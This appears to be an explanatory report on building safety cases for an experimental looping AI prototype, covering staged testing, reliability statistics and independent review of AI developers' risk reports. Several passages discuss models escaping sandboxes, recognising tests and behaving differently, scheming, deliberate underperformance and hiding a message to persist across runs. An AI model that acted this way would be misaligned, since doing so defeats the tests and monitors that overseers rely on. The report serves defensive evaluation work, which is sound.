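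Before running the prototype, the developer could test the barriers by loading a more capable public model onto the isolated server, giving it tools for running code and asking it to get out. This would be better evidence than twelve weeks without an incident, since the prototype might never have tried to get out. Even with a hundredfold gain in efficiency, the prototype should be no more capable than public models of that class, so their failure to escape would be useful evidence that the sandbox and the virtual machine work. The US agencies advise using AI attackers only where they could not harm critical systems if they went beyond their task, so the physical inspection has to come before this test. An attack might also fail only because the model was badly prompted or lacked the right tools, so human testers should try as well.

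Containment does not reduce the risk that someone steals the prototype on a memory stick or that a researcher follows its advice. For those risks, the developer has to rely on the locked room, the divided key and the five people allowed in.

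## Testing in stages

Testing in stages limits how much the developer commits to before finding out that an assumption was wrong. A stage is a part of the experiment with fixed conditions, such as the model size, the number of passes through the loop and the list of people with access. A hold point is a stage boundary that the developer may cross only after somebody has reviewed specified evidence. A stop rule is a condition, set in advance, under which testing ends.

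A hold point is only a pause unless it specifies the evidence needed to proceed. Help Net Security reports that when OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold in August 2026, it wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", but nobody outside the company could tell from that phrase when it had enough. A stricter hold point would specify the test, the result the developer expects and the results that would keep the run on hold. The developer should write down the expected result before the test, because people can explain away almost any surprise once they have seen it.

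### Chicago Pile-1

The first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, started up on December 2, 1942, in a squash court at the University of Chicago. It was a stack of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium inside. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other uranium atoms. The reproduction factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Enrico Fermi's group wanted to bring k just above 1, which nobody had done before.

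The group began with thirty piles that were too small to sustain a reaction because too many neutrons escaped through the sides (Allardice and Trapnell, 1946, *The First Pile*). To test the material, they put a neutron source at the bottom and measured how quickly the neutron intensity fell towards the top. The slower the fall, the higher k would be in a very large pile of the same material. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) gives k as 1.032 and 1.039 for uranium oxide in two brands of graphite, and 1.07 for uranium metal. The group therefore knew in advance that a big enough pile would work, and roughly how big it had to be.

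Fermi's team took readings as they added layers to the full pile. If k for the material had been exactly 1, the neutron intensity at the centre, A, would have grown in proportion to the square of the pile's effective radius, R, so R²/A would have stayed constant. Because k was higher, the ratio fell, and it would reach zero where the reaction became self-sustaining. It was 390 at layer 15, 229 at layer 29, 70 at layer 45, 25 at layer 51 and 9.5 at layer 54. A straight line through the readings at layers 45 and 47 reaches zero near layer 53. A line through layers 47 and 51 gives layer 55, and one through layers 51 and 54 gives layer 56, where Fermi puts the critical point. Each forecast was either correct or slightly early, which is safer than being late.

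The design estimates of the pile's reactivity were too low, which was the dangerous direction. The group had planned a full sphere and had enclosed the pile in balloon cloth so that they could pump out the air, which absorbs neutrons, if the reaction fell short. The pile reached critical size before the sphere was complete, and readings taken during construction revealed the problem in time. Fermi later worked out that the estimates of k from the small piles had been too low by about 0.003 or 0.004. With all its controls removed, the finished pile had an effective k of 1.0006, so the error was at least five times as large as the margin by which the pile exceeded the critical point.

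Well before the pile reached the layer at which it could become critical, the builders put strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, into slots in it. Any one strip was enough to prevent a chain reaction, and the builders removed them all once a day to take a reading. On the day of the test, George Weil pulled the last control rod out in steps of about six inches or a foot. Each time, Fermi predicted where the line on the recorder would level off, and the group waited until it did. Late in the morning an automatic safety rod slammed into the pile because somebody had set its threshold too low, and the group stopped for lunch. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi asked for another foot and predicted that this time the line would keep climbing. It did, and the reactor ran for 28 minutes.

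The group had several ways to stop the pile. Magnets held two safety rods out of it, and if the neutron intensity passed a limit, the magnets let go and weights pulled the rods in. Another weighted rod hung from a rope, and Norman Hilberry stood ready to cut the rope with an axe. Three men on a platform above the pile could flood it with a cadmium solution. These devices shared no instrument, motor or person, but they all depended on neutron absorption, which the group understood well and had tested in the same pile.

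People with axes and buckets could not have stopped a reaction that grew quickly. Most neutrons leave a splitting atom almost instantly, but a small percentage come out seconds later. With k at 1.0006, the reaction could grow only with the help of these delayed neutrons, so its intensity doubled about once a minute. If the instant neutrons alone could have sustained it, the intensity would have doubled in a small fraction of a second, according to *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*. Ten days later the group ran the pile at about 200 watts, but went no higher because of the radiation outside the building.

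The developer of the example prototype can copy the small piles, the steps and the predictions, but has no equivalent of R²/A, because nobody knows of a measurement that falls to zero as a model approaches dangerous ability. Training takes weeks, which gives people time to intervene. But the trained prototype could do a great deal within an hour, before anyone had read its output, so the developer has to rely on the barriers and the power timer. Chicago's reliance on Fermi's own assurances was a weakness that nobody should copy. The Atomic Heritage Foundation notes that the project chose the campus site after he gave assurances that an accident was very unlikely.

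### TGN1412

The drug trial that began in London on March 13, 2006, also had a safety margin and official approval. Six healthy volunteers received TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells called T cells by attaching to the CD28 receptor. All six suffered multiorgan failure, according to the BMJ article *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*.

The volunteers' dose seemed to leave a wide safety margin. According to *TGN1412*, a review of the case, monkeys had received 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every week for four weeks without apparent harm. The volunteers received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, a five-hundredth of that. Slides hosted by PMDA, the Japanese drug regulator, also report that the antibody bound to the receptor identically in humans and monkeys. The British government's expert group concluded that the animal studies had not predicted a safe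 dose "even though current regulatory requirements were met" (Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial*).

One reason was that the monkeys were a poor model. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how researchers choose human doses, explains that CD28 is distributed differently on human effector memory T cells. The drug therefore caused a different kind of reaction in people, one that no dose given to the monkeys could have revealed. The same review describes fialuridine, an antiviral drug that killed five people in a 1993 trial after tests in several species had shown no sign of the problem.

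The other reason was that the margin measured the dose instead of its effect. The expert group calculated that 0.1 milligrams per kilogram would occupy about 86% to 91% of the volunteers' CD28 receptors. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* describes a later laboratory method that gave 45% to 80%, which is still a lot for a first dose. In slides for the European Medicines Agency (EMA), Sims estimates that 0.001 milligrams per kilogram would occupy 10%. In the simplest model of binding, the occupied share is D/(D + K), where D is the dose and K is the dose that fills half the receptors. Sims's figure implies a K of 0.009 milligrams per kilogram. The formula then gives 92% at the volunteers' dose and over 99.9% at the monkeys' dose, so cutting the dose by a factor of 500 would have freed fewer than a tenth of the receptors.

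European guidance for high-risk drugs of this type now starts from the smallest dose expected to have any biological effect. For TGN1412, Sims puts this at about 0.001 milligrams per kilogram, a hundredth of what the volunteers received. The guidance also favours sentinel dosing, in which doctors treat one person and wait before treating anyone else. In the London trial, doctors treated all six volunteers minutes apart on the same morning. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* reports that the expert group recommended giving the drug to one volunteer after another. EMA's *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* adds criteria for stopping a study (stop rules) and rules for moving to the next dose (hold points).

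That revision followed another death, in a French trial in 2016. *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* notes that the compound was new to humans, but other drugs with the same target had already been through several clinical trials. Those earlier trials were not enough to protect the volunteers in France.

The prototype's limit on training operations is a similarly doubtful margin, because it measures what goes into the model instead of the effect. If the developer followed the newer drug rules, it would start the trained prototype at one pass through the loop, where the design should differ least from an ordinary small model. Staff would run one copy and examine the results before starting a second.

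### The prototype reactor rule

American nuclear law lets developers support a new reactor design with analysis, test programmes, operating experience or a combination, so they don't always need test results to get permission for a test. This rule, Section 50.43(e) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to reactors that differ significantly from the water-cooled designs licensed before 1997, or that rely on innovative safety features. The evidence must cover each safety feature and how the features affect one another, and it must include enough data to check the tools used for the safety calculations.

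Alternatively, the developer can test a prototype plant under normal conditions, during changes in operation and in specified accident sequences. The regulator may then impose extra requirements on the prototype's location, safety features and operation to protect the public and staff during testing. The rule uses additional protection to make up for missing knowledge, as do a locked room and a one-hour timer for an experimental AI model.

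The Code of Federal Regulations defines a prototype plant as similar to the standard design in all features and size, apart from any additional safety features. Its test results should therefore apply to the plants that follow. The example prototype's results, however, would not apply to a large looping model in the same way.

### A sequence for a new architecture

For the example prototype, the stages could look like this:

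| Stage | What the developer predicts | What stops the test |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis on paper | Depth per pass, memory use, and what can survive from one run to the next | The code has more depth than the design, or stores something the design does not mention |
| Toy tasks | How many passes each puzzle needs | The model needs far fewer passes, or keeps improving after the predicted limit |
| Small training runs | Loss and test scores at the next checkpoint | A score above the predicted range, or a faster-growing lead over an ordinary model |
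| Contained tests | Scores at each number of passes | A score above its ceiling, a sign of memory between runs, or any failure of a barrier |
| Larger size or wider access | The effect of the one condition that changes | Any result that the earlier stages had ruled out |

Mistakes caught on paper do the least harm, because nothing has run yet. For instance, with 20 layers of the width assumed earlier, each pass should add 1,520 to the opaque serial depth. If the finished code adds more, the engineers have built a different design from the one the reviewers read about.

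For the toy tasks, the developer trains a model with a few million parameters only on made-up puzzles. One puzzle might list arrows between numbered boxes and require the model to find the box at the end of a twelve-arrow route. If the loop follows one arrow per pass, the model needs twelve passes. If four passes are enough, it has probably learned to join short routes into longer ones, doubling their length each time. That would be harmless in a puzzle, but the loop would be doing more reasoning per pass than assumed by the developer, who would have to revise the predictions for every later stage.

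The small training runs come next, with an ordinary model trained alongside for comparison. The developer uses their results to make the scaling forecasts for the prototype, and could pause its training at 10^21 and 3 × 10^21 operations before reaching the limit of 10^22. At each pause, the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment, and tests it before training continues. If a test gives a surprising result, the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint, an option the doctors in London did not have. However, each checkpoint is another file to guard and delete, and an ability that appears suddenly between two checkpoints will be present before anyone has tested for it.

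In the contained tests, staff could raise the number of passes in steps, as reactor operators withdraw a control rod. They could try one pass, then two, four, eight and sixteen, and write down a prediction before each step. In the looping model from Meta, scores on school mathematics levelled off by the fifth pass. If the developer expects a similar levelling off but the prototype is still improving steadily at sixteen passes, staff should stop testing even if the scores are low, because the developer was wrong about how the loop works. Staff should test the prototype on multiple-choice questions before letting it write free text.

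Results that are worse than predicted also need an explanation before the next stage. The design may be weak, but poor elicitation or a model that deliberately underperforms would produce the same results.

The stated constraints rule out a larger model or wider access, so the last stage in the table would need a new safety case. The developer should change only one condition at a time. If staff double the passes and let the prototype run code on the same day, they won't know which change caused any odd behavior that follows. But two changes that are harmless separately may be dangerous together, which is presumably why the American reactor rule covers features that affect one another. Five conditions with two settings each have 32 combinations, too many to test thoroughly. The developer can pick the combinations most likely to matter, such as more passes together with code, and make each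 a separate stage.

Thresholds should start low. The false alarm in Chicago delayed Fermi's group by a few hours, whereas a threshold set too high might not have triggered a shutdown when they needed one. Repeated false alarms will tempt staff to raise the threshold, so changing a stop rule should require the same approval as crossing a hold point.

### What 3,000 clean runs prove

Suppose the prototype completes 3,000 contained runs without an incident. It could not do this on one machine with full-length runs, because twelve weeks contain only 2,016 hours, but shorter runs or a second copy would make it possible. If p is the chance of an incident in one run, and the runs are independent, the chance of 3,000 clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^3000. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

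(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 1/1,000

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If p were any higher, the chance of seeing at least one incident would have been over 95%.

The true rate could be far below the bound, or zero. But the test cannot exclude a rate of nearly 1 in 1,000, and at that rate 30,000 further runs would produce about 30 incidents. To reduce that number to one, the developer would need 90,000 clean runs. The problem is worse in other fields. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, cite a calculation that a self-driving car would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as the average American driver. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, conclude that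 testing alone is insufficient when people need very high confidence, and recommend surrounding AI components with simpler guards that engineers can fully understand.

### A cautious Bayesian estimate

Bishop and colleagues draw stronger conclusions from the same incident-free runs in two ways. First, they estimate the probability that a limited number of further runs will be free of incidents, which is easier than estimating the long-term incident rate. Second, they take account of what the assessor had good reason to believe before the test, expressed as a probability P that the system contains no dangerous fault and its incident rate is therefore exactly zero.

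If there is a fault, nobody knows how often it would cause an incident, and a convenient guess could make the result look better than it should. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, therefore look for the most pessimistic possibility. They prove that in the worst case all the remaining probability sits on a single incident rate, q. After n clean runs, the chance that the next m runs will also be clean is

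[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

The numerator is the chance of n + m clean runs, and the denominator is the chance of the n clean runs that have already happened. We then find the q that makes the result as low as possible. This worst value is neither very high nor very low, because a frequent fault would almost certainly have shown up during the test, and a very rare one probably won't show up in the next m runs.

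Let x = (1 − q)^n, the chance that a faulty system gets through the test cleanly. With P = 0.9 and as many further runs as past ones, the chance of at least one incident is

0.1(x − x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x)

This reaches its maximum of 2.6% when x is about 0.487. After 3,000 runs, that value of x corresponds to a fault that occurs about once in 4,200 runs.

Counting 1,000 imaginary prototypes gives the same result. Of these, 900 have no fault and 100 have the worst kind. About 49 of the faulty ones get through 3,000 runs without an incident, so 949 prototypes pass the test. About 25 of those 949, or 2.6%, will have an incident in the next 3,000 runs.

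If the number of further runs is ten times larger, at 30,000, x² becomes x^11, and the worst fault is rarer, causing an incident about once in 12,000 runs. About 78 of the 100 faulty prototypes would pass the test, and about 71 of those would have an incident in the further runs. The risk for a prototype that passes is therefore 7.3% (71 of 978). However many further runs there were, this risk would never exceed 10%, the probability before the test that the prototype has a fault.

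Most of the improvement from a bound that allows 30 incidents to a 7.3% chance of any incident comes from assuming P = 0.9 at the start. With P = 0.5, the same formulas give 17% and 40%. Bishop and colleagues warn that even expensive, carefully checked systems have had serious faults. The control system of the first Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it, and early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

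They would not start with a high probability that a complex system based on machine learning has no faults, but they think this may be reasonable for a simple safety monitor in a controlled setting, such as one that brakes a vehicle when it approaches a fixed obstacle too fast. For the example prototype, the 90% should therefore apply to something like the timer that cuts the power after an hour. Every full-length run tests the timer, so 3,000 on-time shutdowns are good evidence that it works. The same runs provide almost no evidence about the network barrier unless something tries to get out.

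Bishop and colleagues also show how to use the method to pace an expansion. With P = 0.9, a clean record supports roughly 95% confidence in about five times as many further runs. Four clean weeks of continuous one-hour runs (672 runs) would therefore cover another 3,360. One machine would take 20 weeks to complete them, and ten machines would take two. A developer who adds copies after a good start therefore reaches the next review much sooner.

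A single incident proves there is a fault, so P drops to zero. If the developer repairs the fault, it is more cautious to keep the old record, including the failure, and assume the repair changed nothing than to start a new count, according to a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright described in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025). If every failure rate is equally likely at the start, the chance that the next run fails is (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r failures in n runs. Reducing that chance to 1 in 1,000 takes 998 runs with no failures, or 1,998 runs in total with one failure.

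### When later runs differ from earlier ones

Both calculations assume that later runs resemble earlier ones. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a car tested only in summer, whose record is a poor guide to how it will perform in winter. The assumption also fails when the system changes. Unless the developer can show that a change made the system no less safe, the count has to start again, and every hold point in the prototype's sequence exists because something is about to change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) mentions methods for carrying confidence across a change, but they rely on reasons to think that the change is an improvement, and a model being larger or more capable is not such a reason.

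The runs must also be independent. If staff send the prototype 3,000 slightly different versions of one question, they may in effect have repeated a single test 3,000 times. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that for an assessor who doubts independence, cautious confidence rises with the number of clean runs up to a maximum, then falls towards zero. One explanation is that near-copies of a single test would also produce a very long record without failures. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the fall does not occur for a system that might be completely free of faults, which is another reason to apply the statistics to a simple timer instead of the model.

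Unlike a car's brakes, an AI model can break the assumption by recognising a test and behaving differently in it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell test transcripts from transcripts of real use. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested than when they were not.

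For such a model, 3,000 clean tests limit the incident rate only in situations that look like tests. If the model recognised 99% of the runs as tests, only 30 runs would show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test. The 95% upper bound on the incident rate in those situations would be about 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000. The Bayesian estimate has the same problem, since a fault that appears only outside tests can go undetected however many tests are run.

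The problem is less serious for the example prototype than for a commercial model, because every run takes place in the same room with the same five people, and there is no later release in which it could start behaving badly. With a billion parameters and filtered training data, the prototype may also be poor at recognising tests. The developer could check this with the sorting task that Needham and colleagues used, but a low score might only reflect poor elicitation. Schoen and colleagues could see awareness of testing in the models' written reasoning, but the prototype would leave no such record.

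The danger is greatest when the developer wants to give more people access or connect the prototype to a tool. The new setting may look less like a test, and the clean record from the locked room would then be weakest as evidence when the developer most wants to rely on it. The developer should start the new setting with the same precautions as the original first run: one copy, the lowest number of passes, and barriers that have passed their own tests.

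## Independent review of the claimed safeguards

In the staged tests described above, the developer writes each prediction, runs the test and decides whether the result is close enough to carry on. The developer also wants the experiment to go ahead. An outside reviewer can correct for that bias, but reviewers are often independent in only some respects.

### What makes a reviewer independent

A reviewer who owns shares in the company or depends on its fees can lose money by reporting bad news. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) therefore makes it a condition that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Even without financial ties, a company that chooses its own reviewer can choose a lenient one. The reviewer's access limits what they can discover, and their freedom to publish affects who else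 learns of it. Unless the reviewer can also stop the work, the experiment may end before a bad finding changes anything.

Few people are independent of the developer, have full access to the evidence, and can act on what they find. A professor with no ties to the developer can publish freely but may have seen only a public summary. The developer's head of safety can see everything and perhaps halt the run, but is paid by the company.

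### Reading, inspecting and attacking

Review involves three jobs that need different people. Suppose the safety case claims that the example prototype carries nothing over from one run to the next because staff erase the looping state after every run. Somebody checking the argument would notice that the conclusion doesn't follow, since the program might also keep a file of earlier text on the disk. Somebody checking the evidence would watch in person as staff erase the state, then inspect the disk. An attacker would try to make something carry over to the next run, for instance by hiding a message where the software looks for its settings.

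Reviewers can check the safety case's argument, inspect the safeguards or try to break them. Checking the argument requires patience and a copy of the document, inspection mostly requires access, and attacking the safeguards requires skill, time and permission to break things. When a developer says that independent experts have reviewed the safety case, they may mean only that someone read it, so a published review should state which kinds of review were done.

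### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, mostly checked an argument. Google DeepMind had published the case in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and its top claim was that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm in this way. The argument had two premises:

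1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and what setting it is in.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks one or the other.

DeepMind supported the first premise with published research and its own threat analysis, and the second with tests on tasks that stand in for real scheming. The argument doesn't require proving that the model has good intentions, which would be much harder.

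The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, developed with John Rushby. The writer of a case sets out claims, arguments and evidence separately, and reviewers then check each element and attach defeaters. The goal is "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible remaining doubt could change the conclusion. Smaller doubts may remain, but someone has to assess and openly accept them.

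Assurance 2.0 also has assessors weigh evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a prototype that cannot plan an escape would fail a planning test 95% of the time, and one that can would still fail it 60% of the time, because nobody yet knows how to get the best from the design. A failure is then only about 1.6 times as likely if the prototype cannot plan an escape, so an assessor who was 50% confident that it cannot should become 61% confident. Barrett and colleagues made this kind of comparison in words because they considered numbers too subjective. They judged DeepMind's tests to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on those tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use.

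Their most interesting objection was to the first premise. In July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls let through a single bad change that nobody was trying to hide. Both were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. They still weaken the premise, because a scheming model that could pass off one harmful change as routine work would not need to be as stealthy as the best human.

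DeepMind had also relied on the claim that people under normal workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found that this claim was supported by a short paragraph of analogy and no worked examples. They added that AI systems work faster than employees and can produce more than anyone has time to read, and that many copies may make the same mistake at once.

Other concerns were about what the case covered. DeepMind did not define severe harm. It did not specify whether "the model" included long-term memory, tools and the software around it, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The case also did not state what would make it invalid. It relied on the model lacking certain abilities, but DeepMind was presumably working to improve some of them because they make a product more useful.

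Barrett and colleagues then wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments for the opposite conclusion. In one, they disputed the use of the test results, partly because DeepMind had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could. In another, they disputed the reliance on human oversight. In the last, they argued that in aviation, nuclear power and medicine, tests of a finished product are never enough without evidence about how the organisation built it.

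Some of the reviewers' findings matter less than others. They listed many departures from their own notation, including the "or" in the second premise, but an argument of that form can be valid, and DeepMind had not set out to follow Assurance 2.0. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release. Their objection about CrowdStrike applies in both cases.

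The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they started and commented on a draft near the end. In between, six people spent about a day a week for three months on published material, and they had to work out for themselves what system the case was about and how it might cause harm. They write that with closer contact, they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing analysis.

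They therefore recommend that a developer state which decision the case supports, describe the system and its surroundings, explain how long the case stays valid, and admit which parts are weakest. Each reviewer should work out the routes to harm alone, before reading the developer's list or meeting the other reviewers, so that nobody's first idea limits everyone else's. If some evidence has to stay secret, the developer should disclose that it exists, explain what it supports, and show it to trusted reviewers.

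The developer of the example prototype could follow most of this advice more easily than DeepMind could. The prototype's setup is one machine in one room, which takes a page to describe, and the stated constraints already include an end date.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The nonprofit METR has had more contact with the company it reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts, internal documents, written answers and staff interviews. In March 2026, for a review of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received passages missing from the public report, an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) found that the part of another Anthropic report on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes,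 and METR published both its original review and an updated one so readers could see the effect of its criticism.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 argues from eight claims that the risk from misaligned models is low. The claims include that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may be useful as criticism but is not independent in any of the senses above, since Claude is the family of models being assessed.

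*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives METR's best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

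The independent reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion for their own reasons and rejected much of its argument, so saying only that they agreed with Anthropic would be accurate but misleading. Their agreement should encourage the developer of the example prototype only a little. The prototype's safety case also rests on limited capability, but its new architecture has no track record, whereas METR has measured Anthropic's models for years and one of Anthropic's supporting claims draws on experience with its earlier models.

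For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

In later work, METR had much better access but was more restricted in what it could disclose. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic supplied internal data for it between mid-August and late October, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it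 could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would help other companies go faster, increasing the risk METR was worried about. This defence is reasonable if the redacted material is a list of techniques. It also means that the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, so METR's independence matters more.

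In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A similar disagreement could arise at any of the prototype's hold points. If the developer alone decides whether a score has passed its ceiling, it could weaken the ceiling by interpreting it leniently.

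### Evaluators inside the companies

After the escapes and break-ins of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders into their offices. Companies had also pledged in an accord with the White House to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

OpenAI's pilot review of its AI monitoring system ran from July 21 to August 11. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could look at internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both had an escort and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI also has agreements with METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming; and Transluce and Goodfire, which build tools for examining the inner workings of models.

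Anthropic went further in October, when it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, and those at the highest work almost as employees do. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest level of access and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

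| Review | What the reviewers could see | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's safety case, April 2026 | Published material and a clarification of the top claim | Their paper, after DeepMind commented on a draft |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | A full review, but Anthropic held a veto |
| OpenAI pilot, July and August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some staff | A broad summary, with redactions they could not disclose on their own |
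| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Most of what Anthropic's risk assessors see, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Findings without a veto, with narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |

Outside reviewers with access have already found that the monitoring of AI agents at both companies was weaker than public evidence had suggested. Even preparing for a review can uncover problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that assembling records to share with METR led the company to find a break-in that its first search had missed.

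Critics doubt that these evaluators are independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, partly because it acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such close ties to a client would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, because a bank supervisor has the government's authority, whereas Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR.

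Evaluators also have commercial ties to AI companies, though these are weaker than the social ones. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. However, AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which it also relies on for its own research and engineering, so a company that withdrew this support would make METR's work harder. Faculty, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is part of Accenture, which earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. A damaging finding could therefore cost Accenture more than it would cost a donor-funded nonprofit.

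Gyges makes the stronger argument about authority, because none of the four arrangements in the table gives the reviewers power to stop anything. The complaint about social ties is harder to act on. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite having money. Many of the people who understand these systems well have worked at the companies that build them, including METR's founder, Beth Barnes, who came from OpenAI and DeepMind. Excluding everyone with such a past would leave very few reviewers.

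### Managers who can say no

Managers inside a company often have the power to stop work. Under guidelines OpenAI published in September, any of several senior managers could veto a training run. Anthropic's policy gives vetoes over large capability advances to its chief scientist, chief executive and board, and to a trust that appoints some of the directors. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company to keep it.

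Separate vetoes help most when their holders have separate information. Suppose each of four managers has a 30% chance of noticing a fatal flaw in a safety argument. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%. If all four read the same summary and rely on the same engineer's assurance, that chance may be little better than 30%. Sharing an employer and a launch schedule also makes them less independent. The developer of the example prototype could give a veto to one manager who has inspected the room in person and whose pay does not depend on the project. This would probably help more than three more signatures from people who have read the summary.

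### The case against safety cases

Reviewers can improve a safety case, but some critics doubt the method itself. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for and find evidence that it is, but they ask different questions than they would if they were looking for ways it could cause harm.

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod Review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had been a paper exercise. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe, and they left many of the hazards they had listed unresolved. The project had an independent adviser, but the review found the adviser's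 checks lax. A new architecture has no service record, but people can similarly assume that a prototype is safe before checking, because it is small and has a long list of restrictions.

Feakins and colleagues call this failure "paper safety" and think AI developers risk repeating it. They argue that the case for using the method in AI rests on its record in older industries, so it fails if AI developers borrow the name without the techniques. For example, they object to proposals to turn good safety arguments into fixed standards, because the method is meant to let each operator argue from its own circumstances. They also object to separate safety cases for different phases of a model's life, such as a "pretraining safety case", because a decision in one phase affects the risks in all the others.

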